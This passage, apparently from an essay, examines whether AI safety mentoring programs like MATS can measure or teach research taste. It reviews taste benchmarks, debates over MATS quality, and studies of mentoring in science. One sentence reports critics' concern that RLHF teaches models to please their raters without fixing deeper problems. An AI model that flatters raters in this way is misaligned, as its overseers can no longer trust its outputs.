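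Their shared taste didn't help them predict results. It may partly have been a preference for sophisticated methods, since Wen and colleagues found that people were often misled when the more mathematically complex of two ideas was the worse one.

This is the main risk in treating agreement with a mentor as learning. Suppose one of these specialists mentors a fellow who gradually comes to share his preferences about ideas. He would probably conclude that the fellow's judgment had improved, and his colleagues might agree because they share some of his preferences. Yet the fellow might be no better at predicting which ideas work.

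AI safety researchers often disagree about which research proposals are better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten of these researchers score AI-written proposals for safety research. Some came from MATS, and all had between six months and four years of experience. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another shared that preference only 53% of the time.

The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. According to Baig and colleagues, this didn't increase overall agreement with researchers outside the pair, which was 49% afterward. Agreement reached 68% for judgments made with strong confidence. The final benchmark keeps only confident judgments in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five, and agreement on those is about 77%. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so they might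 have agreed more after a careful reading.

If those figures are typical, a fellow who learns to match her mentor's preferences exactly might match another mentor's only about half the time. Recordings of the discussions suggest some reasons for the disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 23%, they disagreed about how a technique or a future AI system would behave, which experiments might eventually settle. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently, which experiments would not settle.

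### What counts as a right answer

Other recent tests also claim to measure research taste or something close to it, but a good score means something different on each.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) use an approach close to Wen and colleagues'. They define the better of two ideas as the one with the higher score on a particular benchmark's public leaderboard, so "research success" in the title means performance on an existing benchmark.

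*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) also scores participants by their results, but has them design a whole series of experiments. Each participant gets a fixed problem, decides what to try and interprets the outcome, while an AI agent writes all the code. The score depends on how much computing time the participant needs to reach a given result, compared with the best human expert on that problem. This would suit a mentored program in one respect, because fellows who had only become better programmers would score little higher. Jaffe and Sherburn count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but their test leaves it out. It is also expensive, at about $9,100 for each attempt by a human expert.

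Some of the habits that Jaffe and Sherburn noticed would be easier to check. The strongest human participants began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. A grader could look for this in a fellow's work without waiting to see how the project turned out.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines research taste as the judgment of what to read, which problems to pursue and which methods to try. Zhong and colleagues have AI models write proposals using only papers published up to 2025, then measure how closely the proposals match what researchers in the same area published in 2026. A high score means that a proposal resembles what the field did, which may not be what it should have done. Zhong and colleagues accept that a proposal with no match could be a good direction that nobody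 has taken yet. If a program tested its fellows this way, they could score well by following fashion. *TastyBench* has a similar weakness because it relies on how quickly papers collect citations.

*TIGER* (2026) trains a model to generate ideas that a particular researcher will like. In a first trial, two doctoral students rated 227 ideas to provide the training data. Taste here means personal preference, so researchers can't be wrong about their own taste.

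A program could therefore choose a test that made its fellows look better. If the fellows had mostly absorbed their mentors' views, their scores would rise on a test based on expert opinion but might not on one based on results.

### Comparing juniors with editors

No published study seems to have given researchers a test of this kind before and after training. The closest evidence compares people at different career stages. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, reduced each of 120 published management research articles to its question and theoretical framing, then had people guess which of four journal tiers had published it.

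The 48 journal editors and editorial board members were right 36.2% of the time, and the 174 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers 31.7%. Guessing would give 25%. When Gong and colleagues took each group's majority vote, the two groups were almost equally accurate, at 41.6% and 40.8%. Accuracy didn't depend on career stage, familiarity with the topic or confidence.

Editors have had many more years to learn this judgment, and journals presumably chose them partly for having it. Both teaching and selection should have put them well ahead, so a lead of less than five points is surprisingly small. But the test may have understated their skill. Journals also judge methods and results, which the summaries left out, and a journal's rank is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality. Management research is also very different from alignment research.

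Experts can sometimes tell when their judgment is worth trusting. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts correctly predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences only about 20% of the time, but they were right 80% of the time on the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of the time on those they considered least predictable. A test for fellows should therefore ask how confident they are, because a fellow who has learned which of her hunches to check has become a better researcher, even if she still makes as many mistakes.

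### Mentoring exercises as measures

Some mentoring exercises already produce scores. A fellow who follows Neel Nanda's advice to predict her mentor's answers could count how many she got right. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that a trainee list research ideas and ask a mentor she respects to rate each from 1 to 10. They then discuss any they still disagree about after some reflection. In the interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad*, he called this probably the most useful of his exercises. Like Nanda, he values a mentor's opinion as a quick substitute for months of testing.

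That is a good argument for using the exercises as training, but both exercises need changes before they can measure taste. A fellow might learn to predict what her mentor will say while thinking he is wrong. Each time, she should record both what she expects him to say and what she thinks herself. If only her predictions improve, she has learned what her mentor thinks without developing her own taste.

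A mentor's ratings of a participant's ideas could rise because the ideas are better, because she has learned what he likes, or because some of them grew out of his suggestions. He may also be kinder to someone he has worked with for twelve weeks. A program could reduce this leniency by having him rate ideas from her first and last weeks together, in random order. It could also ask a researcher with a different agenda to rate them. If both raters scored her later ideas higher, she would probably have learned more than one person's preferences, although the specialists in Wen and colleagues' study show that several experts can share a taste that doesn't predict results.

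Olah warns that people absorb much of their taste from their advisor and collaborators, and suggests asking how that group's taste has been wrong over the past few years. He also quotes Christian Szegedy, another AI researcher, who said that most of his research errors came from listening to the criticisms of mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but cautions against survivorship bias, because researchers who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

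Olah also recommends noticing when other people try an idea you have had, and comparing their actual results with what you expected. Most researchers have far more ideas than they can test, so other people's papers can show them how some of the rest turned out. To turn this exercise into a measure, fellows would have to record their predictions in advance, and the program could score them a year or two later. The measure would miss ideas that nobody tried and many failures that nobody published.

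### Scoring a trainee twice

Suppose a fellow judges 100 pairs of ideas at the start of a program and 100 equally difficult pairs at the end. Each time, she says which idea she thinks will work better. Her mentor answers separately, and experiments later show who was right. The mentor is right 60% of the time. Her two scores could change in four ways:

| | Same answer as the mentor | Right about the results |
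|---|---|---|
| Both scores rise | 54 → 80 | 50 → 66 |
| Only agreement rises | 54 → 80 | 50 → 54 |
| Only accuracy rises | 54 → 54 | 50 → 66 |
| Neither rises | 54 → 54 | 50 → 50 |

Copying the mentor would improve her accuracy a little. She is right when she agrees with him and he is right, or when she disagrees and he is wrong. Call the share of pairs on which they agree *a* and his accuracy *m*. If she is equally likely to agree with him whether he is right or wrong, her accuracy is

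*am* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

When *a* rises, her accuracy rises by (2*m* − 1) times as much. Here *m* is 0.6, so 26 points of extra agreement add about five points of accuracy. They would add 13 points if the mentor were right 75% of the time, and none if the mentor did no better than chance.

If both scores rise, the fellow has learned something that helps her predict results. Her gain of 16 points is about three times what copying would produce. She may have worked out when her mentor is reliable, or combined his views with what she saw in her own experiments. This is the best result for the program, though showing that the program caused it would require giving the same tests to applicants who narrowly missed admission.

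If only agreement rises, she has acquired her mentor's taste, and her four extra right answers are about as many as she would get by copying him. Her mentor would probably rate her highly, and she might get a job on his recommendation. A program that scored her only against his answers would report a large gain in research taste.

A rise in accuracy alone would look like failure on that same test, even though her judgment has improved and, at 66%, she would be more accurate than her mentor. She may have learned from peers, papers or her own experiments, or even from her mentor, if he taught her to check ideas carefully and she then found some of his mistakes.

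If neither score rises, the program hasn't improved her ability to compare ideas enough for the test to detect. She might still have become better at something the test doesn't measure, such as choosing a problem or dropping a failing project.

A hundred pairs are also barely enough to measure one person's improvement. Even if her judgment didn't change, luck could easily move her accuracy by up to 14 points between the two tests, so a rise of 16 is only just distinguishable from luck. Detecting a five-point gain would take about 1,600 answers at each test. A cohort of 100 fellows could provide them by judging 16 different pairs each, but that would measure the average fellow's gain and reveal very little about any one fellow.

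## Why good alignment judgment is hard to verify

In the last example, experiments eventually showed which idea in each pair worked better, so the fellow could get a score. Alignment programs have no comparable results for judging whether a fellow chose the right problem to work on.

### What an answer key would need

Alignment research is meant to improve the behavior of AI systems far more capable than today's. Ryan Kidd has pointed out that nobody can directly observe a reduction in the risk from such systems in the near term, and that the available proxies might be highly misleading. Researchers can test current models, but they disagree about how far the results will apply to more capable ones. In a late 2025 comment on Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organization behind LessWrong, wrote that the Chinese model Kimi K2 was about as likely to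 be safe, if scaled up to superintelligence, as anything Anthropic was building. Kidd replied that he didn't think Anthropic's safety work had zero value. No test of current models could settle that argument. Even if advanced systems turned out to be safe, that wouldn't show who had chosen well, because the reason could be somebody's research or that the problem was easier than people had feared.

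The value of a problem also depends on what everyone else is working on. Another commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* advised founders to look for problems that everyone else is neglecting, rather than start a fifth company to evaluate AI models or a fourth lab for interpretability (the study of what happens inside neural networks). Two fellows could pick the same problem for the same reasons, but if three people were working on it when the first chose and three hundred when the second did, the second choice might be much worse. Anyone grading their choices would have to consider what other researchers were about to start, which neither fellow could have known.

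Luck also makes judgment hard to verify. Suppose a researcher with good judgment picks problems that lead to useful results 20% of the time, and one with poor judgment does so 10% of the time. If each works on ten problems, which could easily take a decade, the second will have at least as many successes as the first 38% of the time. A single project is even less informative. If a researcher is equally likely to be of either kind and one project fails, the chance of good judgment only falls from 50% to 47%. Both calculations assume that people can recognize useful results.

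They often can't agree on that either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method, and it became a standard part of training chatbots. Its defenders argue that it made models better at following instructions and refusing dangerous requests, that it gave researchers a basis for better oversight, and that companies would have adopted something similar anyway. Critics argue that it turned language models into products people would pay for, which drew money into the race to build stronger ones. They also worry that it teaches models to please their raters without fixing deeper problems.

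Kidd has cited the dispute over RLHF as a reason why evaluating safety programs takes technical expertise. But experts still disagree, although both sides have watched the same models for years. Much of the disagreement is about what would have happened without RLHF, which nobody can observe, just as nobody can observe what a MATS fellow would have done without the program. A researcher who chose to work on RLHF in 2017 may have shown excellent judgment or may have done harm.

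Senior researchers disagree about whole agendas. In his 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner was very skeptical of the mathematical research of Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment team, because progress in deep learning had come almost entirely from experiments. A commenter on Lawrence Chan's essay about evaluating newcomers noted that many safety researchers consider some of their colleagues' work roughly useless or even harmful. Evaluators can therefore easily confuse their opinion of someone's agenda with their opinion of the person. The commenter advised judging junior people on core skills that most agendas need, which is fairer to them but leaves out their judgment about which problems to work on.

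The people who judge trainees also tend to share the taste they are judging. The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that when mentors were asked how strongly they believed each of their scholars should receive support to continue their research, the average answer was 8.1 out of 10. These mentors had chosen their scholars, and many had also set or approved the project. A mentor who offers a project on lie detection probably already thinks the problem is important, so their enthusiasm for a scholar's work on it isn't independent evidence that the problem was worth twelve weeks of research.

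### When intuition becomes skill

A mentor might have good intuitions about problems even if nobody can check them. How likely that is depends on how he acquired them. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out when professional intuition deserves trust. They started with opposing views of it. Gary Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who usually considered only one plan and found it was enough because they could draw on more than a decade of experience. Daniel Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do, even after the training school's results showed that the assessments were almost worthless.

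They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Feeling sure is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

One of their examples resembles what a mentored program is meant to do. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about specific cases and identified the cues they were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. The researchers then used the cues to train new nurses. So people can sometimes teach others a judgment that began as a feeling. But these nurses could check their hunches against later blood tests.

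Choosing experiments meets the two conditions reasonably well, because the same bugs and misleading results recur and feedback is quick. A fellow could see dozens of cases in twelve weeks, and her mentor has probably seen thousands. That experience doesn't guarantee skill, since the specialists did no better than chance at comparing published ideas. But they were comparing whole methods, which take much longer to produce results than a single run.

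Choosing research problems well is hard to learn from experience. Feedback is slow, if it comes at all, and even a senior researcher may have made only a dozen or so major choices. The field also keeps changing, so a method that failed on 2023 models might work on 2026 models, and a problem that looked urgent may disappear when companies change how they train their systems. If the cues mentors rely on don't predict much, more experience will make them more confident without making them more accurate.

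Kahneman and Klein call it fractionated expertise when professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others that look similar. A mentor may be excellent at spotting a flawed experiment and mediocre at choosing problems, without noticing the difference. The fellow he mentors has even less chance of noticing. She has seen him be right about her experiments all summer, so she will naturally trust him about which problems matter too.

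### Passing on a fashion

Feedback can also be prompt but misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he was giving them the disease.

If mentors recommend a research topic, funders pay for work on it and employers hire people who know it, a fellow who chooses it will do well. Her success can then look like evidence that the topic was good. One commenter on Kidd's post observed that start-ups ultimately get their feedback from the market, while AI safety nonprofits get it mainly from funders, AI companies and prestige in the Bay Area.

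Some evidence suggests that funders reward familiar topics. In interviews for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, funders of independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals on a few existing directions, such as the agendas of MATS mentors, rather than many speculative new ones. Work on a direction can also continue after the reasons for it no longer hold. A commenter on *When is AI safety research harmful* pointed out that work can be very hard to stop once people earn their living from it, especially when outsiders can't evaluate it.

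John Wentworth (2024), an alignment researcher who has mentored at MATS, thinks this has already happened to most of the field. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he writes that he had hoped alignment would settle on shared problems and methods and then progress much faster, but by December 2024 he considered that hope basically dead. He thought the field had settled to some degree, but mostly on problems where progress is easy rather than those likely to decide whether advanced AI goes well. He compared it to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

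If Wentworth is right, mentored programs could teach taste effectively and still do damage, because they would be teaching people to choose easy problems over important ones. An organizer of ILIAD, a conference Wentworth had praised as an exception, replied that he shared some of the concerns but called blanket dismissals silly. He considered research on overseeing AI systems through debate vitally important, and thought that alarming demonstrations of AI behavior, though less exciting as science, probably had considerable influence on policy.

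Nobody can check Wentworth's claim against known answers either. It rests on his own judgment of which problems matter, and people who work on unpopular problems have their own reasons to believe that the popular ones are worthless. Researchers' choice of topics doesn't settle the question. In 2023, Aschenbrenner called interpretability probably the most broadly respected direction in the field, and one commenter estimated that it accounted for a third to a half of MATS projects that winter. Many people may have independently judged it promising, or they may have copied each other. The commenter feared they were copying each other, and thought better of MATS when it later moved away from interpretability.

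MATS has a reasonable defense, since newcomers have to learn from somebody and some deference is probably unavoidable at the start. MATS also picks some mentors specifically for diversity. After interviewing Kidd, the host of The Cognitive Revolution similarly concluded that well-informed people disagree so much that the only defensible approach is to spread bets across research directions. That protects the field better than it protects an individual fellow, who usually spends the program with one stream and one set of opinions about what matters.

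### Execution or strategy

The argument between Kidd and Habryka was partly about which kind of judgment MATS should look for. Kidd had written that the bar at MATS had risen with every program for four years. Habryka replied that the quality of the median participant had obviously been falling for several cohorts. He wrote that by the end of a program, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. He thought recent participants might be better at machine learning than people in the early cohorts, but were worse contributors to the field.

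Kidd thought the claim about half the fellows was wrong. He pointed out that MATS's acceptance rate had fallen from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025, and said that measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently increased. Habryka answered that the falling acceptance rate was part of his worry, because more competition gives people more reason to tailor themselves to whatever MATS measures. He suspected that ratings had risen because more of the mentors wanted little besides machine learning skill.

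The evidence doesn't clearly favor either a rise or a decline in quality. The flat mentor ratings in MATS's later analysis fit poorly with a steady rise but don't show a decline. Someone who attended both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 programs guessed that quality had gone down slightly, but remembered more very weak participants in 2023. He thought most people in the 2025 cohort were very concerned about existential risk, though some seemed never to have thought about it.

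The two sides agreed about what mentors want. Kidd accepted that more and more mentors care mainly about research execution and less about knowledge of AI safety strategy, and he called this "a feature, not a bug". Kidd said that most of the technical mentors whom Habryka himself rated highly also look first for research ability and think people can learn strategy and taste on the job. Others have defended this priority by arguing that senior researchers already have more good ideas than they can carry out. A skeptic asked what they meant by a good idea, since the field seemed to him to lack ideas likely to solve alignment. Kidd expects mentors to value strategic knowledge more as AI takes over running experiments.

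Habryka replied that large employers pressure programs like MATS to produce what he called line workers, when the field also needs people who can lead. He added that a mentor can do good research without knowing what is most important for the field. Kahneman and Klein describe the same split between skills. Habryka agreed that people can often learn taste on the job, but was pessimistic about recruiting people who don't care deeply about the risk.

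If both men are right about learning on the job, MATS may select for and teach execution, while its fellows learn most of their judgment about which problems to work on in their next jobs. A test in the final week of the program would miss whatever they learned later.

Another obstacle, according to a MATS mentor who joined the discussion, is that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that other people can easily evaluate, even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking. He spent a three-month internship in 2017 mostly thinking about AI safety. It produced a few blog posts, and he believed it nudged him toward thinking more deeply afterward. For his latest cohort, he selected people who seemed happy to spend their time mostly thinking, too. At least one stream openly recruits on similar grounds. Richard Ngo's stream has no required qualifications and looks for very clear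 and curious thinking, according to MATS's applicant page, *Richard Ngo*.

Another critic, Jeremy, accused MATS of having removed nearly all the mentors who worked on real problems and replaced them with people working on easy, useless ones. Kidd said this referred to two mentors, both of whom he thought did important research. He said the decision had been difficult and that MATS had drawn on feedback from past scholars and a selection committee that included experts in the mentors' field. Jeremy later praised MATS as the best-run organization he had encountered, but said that deferring to a committee was no excuse if most of the field had its priorities wrong. In his view, adding more experts from that field wouldn't have helped.

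### Partial substitutes

Even without an answer key, a program could collect evidence about its fellows' judgment about which problems to work on. Each fellow could write down which problem she wanted to work on next and why, and a panel of graders from rival schools of thought could score the proposals without knowing who had written them or whether the writer had attended a program. Kidd has similarly suggested that a panel of experts could assess fellows' work at the end of the program, as a possible early measure of impact.

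Such a panel could recognize good reasoning that doesn't depend on one agenda. A grader who thinks interpretability is overrated can still see that one interpretability proposal would answer its question and another wouldn't. But blinding is only partly effective, since a proposal's topic and vocabulary often reveal the stream it came from. Averaging the scores would also favor proposals that nobody objects to. A neglected problem that one grader loved and three thought pointless would score poorly, and some of the best choices probably divide graders like that at first. Publishing each school's scores separately would at least make the disagreement visible.

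Recorded predictions depend less on opinion. Before starting a project, a fellow could write down what she expects to find within six months, how confident she is, and which result would make her stop. That would show whether she understands the systems she works on, and she couldn't revise her expectations afterward. But it wouldn't show whether the project was important, since she could correctly predict every result of a worthless one. A program that rewarded accuracy would also encourage fellows to choose problems with predictable answers.

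A longer-term prediction can come closer to measuring importance, but then somebody has to decide who was right. When Habryka and Kidd disagreed about several new AI safety organizations, Habryka offered to bet on how well they would have turned out in five years, with a small panel of trusted third parties as judges. The bet would keep either of them from misremembering what he had believed, but the result would still depend on the panel's taste. A program that admits three cohorts a year would also admit fifteen before the bet was settled.

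An evaluator could also check whether other researchers later used a fellow's work, such as by running her code, adopting her method or building a new experiment on her result. This is stronger evidence than a citation, because people rarely spend weeks building on something they consider useless. It also rewards work that opened up a problem for others, which is one reason to choose a problem. But fashion and the credential effect would both inflate the count, because people build more often on popular topics and on work by people they have heard of. Wide use also doesn't establish that an idea helped. RLHF is one of the most widely used ideas from alignment research, and researchers still disagree about whether it helped.

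The last substitute is to review old research once the excitement has passed. Every year, LessWrong users nominate, review and vote on posts from the year before. The delay gives reviewers time to find out whether an idea held up, and written reviews can explain what people got wrong. An alignment program could review its alumni's early project choices in a similar way.

Still, it can take much longer than a year to find out whether a problem was worth working on, and reviewers mostly see work that somebody finished and published. The voters also belong to much the same community that made the work popular, and they can reward things other than good judgment. A few hours after posting his attack on MATS, Jeremy added a note saying it had received too many upvotes, because it was political and aggressive and contained no argument.

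## What comparison-group studies of mentoring found in other fields

Older sciences have no definitive way to judge research taste either, but they have prizes, professorships and decades of citations. Economists and sociologists have used these records to study whether successful mentors produce successful scientists or just attract them. Their studies mostly measured output and careers, but a few also recorded what kind of work people did after training, which is closer to taste.

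### Masters and apprentices

For her 1977 book *Scientific Elite*, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of the 56 Nobel laureates then living in the United States. Of the 92 American laureates she studied, 48 had been students or assistants of another laureate. She thought these mentors passed on standards of work and taste in problems, which are hard to learn from a textbook.

Zuckerman recognized that masters and apprentices choose each other. Ambitious students look for the best laboratories, whose heads can take the most promising applicants. Many Nobel laureates would therefore have trained with other laureates even if the training had added nothing. Laureates can also nominate people for the prize, which could help former apprentices regardless of what they had learned.

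Ordinary mentoring is associated with much smaller differences. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence*, a paper on mentoring for female undergraduates, summarizes a meta-analysis of 166 studies in which having a mentor correlated at 0.19 with academic success and 0.14 with motivation. A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in success, and some of that may reflect existing differences between students who find mentors and those who don't.

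### Mentors who looked alike on paper

Comparing students whose mentors seemed equally good at the time can reduce the selection problem. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, did this with records of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who didn't but who had similar records up to the year of the prize on eleven measures, including publications, citations, number of students and university rank. They reasoned that the matched mentors should have attracted equally talented students, so if the future prizewinners' students did better, it was probably because of something those students had learned.

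The students who graduated before their mentor's prize were 5.2 times as likely as the other mentors' students to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. After Ma and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the students' university, co-authors and citations, these ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4.

The two groups of students looked similar when they graduated. They got first jobs at equally ranked universities, and a sample of them had similar IQ scores. But they may still have differed in research taste. A student who visited the laboratory may have seen talent in a future prizewinner that didn't show up in publication databases. If students with good taste noticed which of two equally cited professors worked on better problems, they would have chosen the future prizewinner, and they might have done just as well without him.

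The adjustment for students' own citations also makes the 2.1 hard to interpret. It removes any advantage that students gained by writing more influential papers, so it could understate what they learned. The remaining advantage is a higher chance of winning a prize than other students with similar citation records, which could come partly from having a famous mentor. Ma and colleagues tried to rule this out by looking only at students who had graduated at least ten years before the prize, and the unadjusted ratios hardly changed. But mentors who become famous can still recommend former students long after they graduate.

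For about the first ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students averaged 28 citations a year, against 37 for the other students. The prizewinners' students then overtook the others. They may have learned to take on problems that are slow to produce results, which would be a sign of good taste. The timing would also fit a boost from their mentors' prizes.

Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues suggest that the mentors taught a skill that students could apply to new problems, such as how to select and frame them. The result could also arise because independent students are more likely both to leave their mentor's topic and to succeed. Mentors seem to value similarity more. In an older study of 62 productive mentors that Ma and colleagues cite, most said their most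 successful protégés were people whose careers closely resembled their own. If a program asks mentors which fellows turned out best, they might also name the ones most like themselves.

The stage of training may matter as well. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained both as graduate students and as postdocs. The researchers' later success was more strongly associated with their postdoctoral mentors than with their graduate mentors. This could mean that mentoring helps more once people have some research experience, which would be encouraging for programs that admit such people. It could also reflect selection, because postdoctoral mentors have more evidence about whom to pick.

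### Influences that nobody chose

People usually choose a mentor for a few reasons and learn about his other traits later. Azoulay, Liu and Stuart (2017), in *Social Influence Given (Partially) Deliberate Matching*, used this to separate influence from selection. Suppose a biologist joins a laboratory because it studies the protein she is interested in. The head of the laboratory also patents his discoveries, but she neither knew nor cared about that when she applied. If she later files patents too, selection is a poor explanation, because patenting played no part in her choice of mentor.

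After adjusting for how postdocs had chosen their advisers, Azoulay, Liu and Stuart concluded that postdocs take up patenting from advisers who patent. This is evidence that mentors can pass on an attitude toward research, but it doesn't show that the attitude was a good one. The conclusion also depends on the adjustment capturing everything relevant about the choice. A postdoc already interested in commercial work might have preferred an adviser who seemed businesslike, even without knowing about the adviser's patents.

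This approach works badly for problem judgment, since fellows usually choose a MATS stream for its problems. It would work better for habits that applicants can't see, such as how soon a mentor drops a failing project or how often he asks for another control experiment. If fellows acquired their mentors' habits, selection would be a less likely explanation.

### Doctors who avoided the draft

The closest precedent for an alignment training program comes from the Vietnam War. The US government was drafting about two thirds of new doctors, who could meet the obligation by joining the Associate Training Program at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency. Associates, later nicknamed "Yellow Berets", spent two or three years doing research under an NIH scientist. Many applicants had shown little interest in research before the war.

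Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2019), in *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, followed the careers of 3,075 men who reached the interview stage between 1965 and 1975, of whom 1,929 joined the program and 1,146 did not. An earlier study had compared alumni with a random sample of medical school professors. Unsuccessful finalists are a fairer comparison group because they had also wanted to join and passed the first screen. Researchers had believed their application cards were lost until an archivist found boxes of them in 2015.

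The people NIH chose still had stronger applications. They had published an average of 1.0 papers before applying, against 0.6 for the others, and 38% belonged to a medical honor society, against 26%. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each man's chance of getting in from his medical school, publications, planned hospital and other records, then weighted the two groups to make them resemble each other. An associate with a weak application, for example, counted for more because he represented the many similar applicants who didn't get a place.

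| Outcome after training | Difference before weighting | Difference after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | +93% | +72% |
| Citations | +132% | +98% |
| First job in research | +21 points | +17 points |
| Publications, among those whose first job was in research | +36% | +31% |
| Share of articles using molecular biology methods | +39% | +27% |
| Share of articles using model organisms, such as fruit flies | +56% | +49% |
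| Share of articles combining disease with laboratory methods | +17% | +10% (could be chance) |

The effects are large for a program of two or three years. Much of the gain in publications came from getting doctors into research, since doctors who only treat patients seldom publish. Among the men who started in research jobs, the associates' lead was less than half as large. Even that figure doesn't isolate how much the program improved them as researchers, because the program may have drawn into research some people who would otherwise have become clinicians and who published less than the rest.

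Anthony Fauci, who later led the US government's infectious disease institute, said that without the program he would probably have been practicing medicine in New York. Other alumni told similar stories. Yet 46% of the men who didn't get in also started in research jobs, compared with 69% of the associates. The weighted estimates imply that a little under a quarter of the associates who went into research did so because of the program. Fauci may well have been one of them, but an evaluator relying only on such accounts could easily have credited the program with the rest too.

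The study's closest evidence about taste is the change in research style. NIH placed its laboratories next to its hospital wards and encouraged associates to move between them. For decades afterward, alumni did more laboratory work than similar applicants. Their clinical trials were also more likely to build on research that had connected a disease with laboratory findings. Azoulay and colleagues describe this as a distinct "translational" style. The evidence for that label is mixed, because the share of articles that met the study's main definition of translational research didn't rise by a statistically significant amount.

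They argue that selection can't easily explain the change in style, because interviewers would have had to detect an aptitude for this kind of research in young doctors, most of whom had never published. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place because he had studied literature. His interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books. Unstructured interviews are also often poor at identifying talent. In 1979 Texas forced a medical school to admit 50 applicants it had interviewed and rejected, and they did about as well as their classmates.

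That is a good argument against the idea that NIH picked people for their translational talent, but applicants also selected themselves. They chose which institutes to apply to and matched with particular laboratories, and successful applicants had applied to more institutes on average. Someone who already liked laboratory work may have made a better impression on a laboratory scientist. By one standard calculation, unrecorded differences would have to matter about 1.7 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole effect on publications. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain everything, although application cards miss traits like enthusiasm for research.

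Azoulay and colleagues also hoped to use the draft lottery, which assigned numbers to men by date of birth. If a low number had made men more likely to join NIH, the lottery would have worked like a randomized experiment. But men whose numbers came up were no more likely to join than others, probably because most had put off their service until after medical school.

Associates who stayed for a third year published 101% more than non-attendees, while those who left after two published 48% more. Azoulay and colleagues take this as evidence against a pure credential effect, since a third year would add little to the prestige of having been at NIH. They also warn that after two years, mentors knew whom they wanted to keep, so the difference may partly reflect selection. A comparison between MATS fellows who got an extension and those who didn't would have the same problem.

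### When the professors disappeared

Doctoral students at the best universities usually have the best careers, partly because the best students go there. The Nazi government changed the quality of many German departments for reasons unrelated to their students. In 1933 and 1934 it dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors, most of them because they were Jewish. Those 41 had produced nearly half of the field's output, measured by citations. Göttingen lost ten of its seventeen mathematicians, while Munich and Hamburg lost none.

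In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used these dismissals to study 690 people who received mathematics doctorates between 1923 and 1938. The method compares the change in students' results in affected departments with the change elsewhere. Suppose the share of students publishing in a top journal fell from 40% to 20% in a department with dismissals, and from 25% to 20% in one without. The first department's fall was 15 points larger. Lasting differences between the departments can't explain those 15 points, and neither can anything that affected the whole country equally, such as Nazi education policy.

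Waldinger then related these changes to changes in faculty quality, measured by average citations per professor. The dismissals didn't lower quality everywhere. Aachen's technical university lost three of its seven mathematicians, but its average rose because those three had been cited less than their colleagues.

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of faculty one standard deviation better |
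|---|---|---|
| Published dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Had any citations over their career | 30% | +16 points |
| Number of career citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

This is stronger evidence than the NIH study because the quality of the faculty changed without students or professors choosing it. The comparison assumes that affected and unaffected departments would otherwise have followed the same trend, and Waldinger reports that their trends matched before 1933. The results cover careers and output, and suggest that the people around a young researcher can affect work published decades later.

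But Waldinger measured the quality of whole departments, not the effect of a student's own supervisor. The dismissed professors could have taught students how to recognize a good problem, but they could also have taught them more mathematics, written recommendations, or introduced them to other mathematicians. Nearly all of these professors left the country or could no longer use university resources, so their students lost all of this at once.

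A companion study by Waldinger, *Peer Effects in Science*, found that the dismissals did not affect the productivity of the professors who stayed. Their productivity depended on the quality of their co-authors, who could be anywhere. Waldinger suggests that young researchers depend more on their department because they don't yet have a network outside it. This fits the idea that people are easiest to influence early in their careers, but contacts may also explain part of the difference.

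### Grants and random assignment

A training grant is a weaker treatment than a mentor, but its effect is easier to estimate because NIH scores the applications. *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) covers all applications for these grants from 1980 to 2000. Receiving a grant led to about one more publication over the next five years, a 20% increase. An ordinary regression on all applicants gave a similar estimate to a comparison of applicants near the funding cutoff, so selection didn't distort the regression estimate much in this case.

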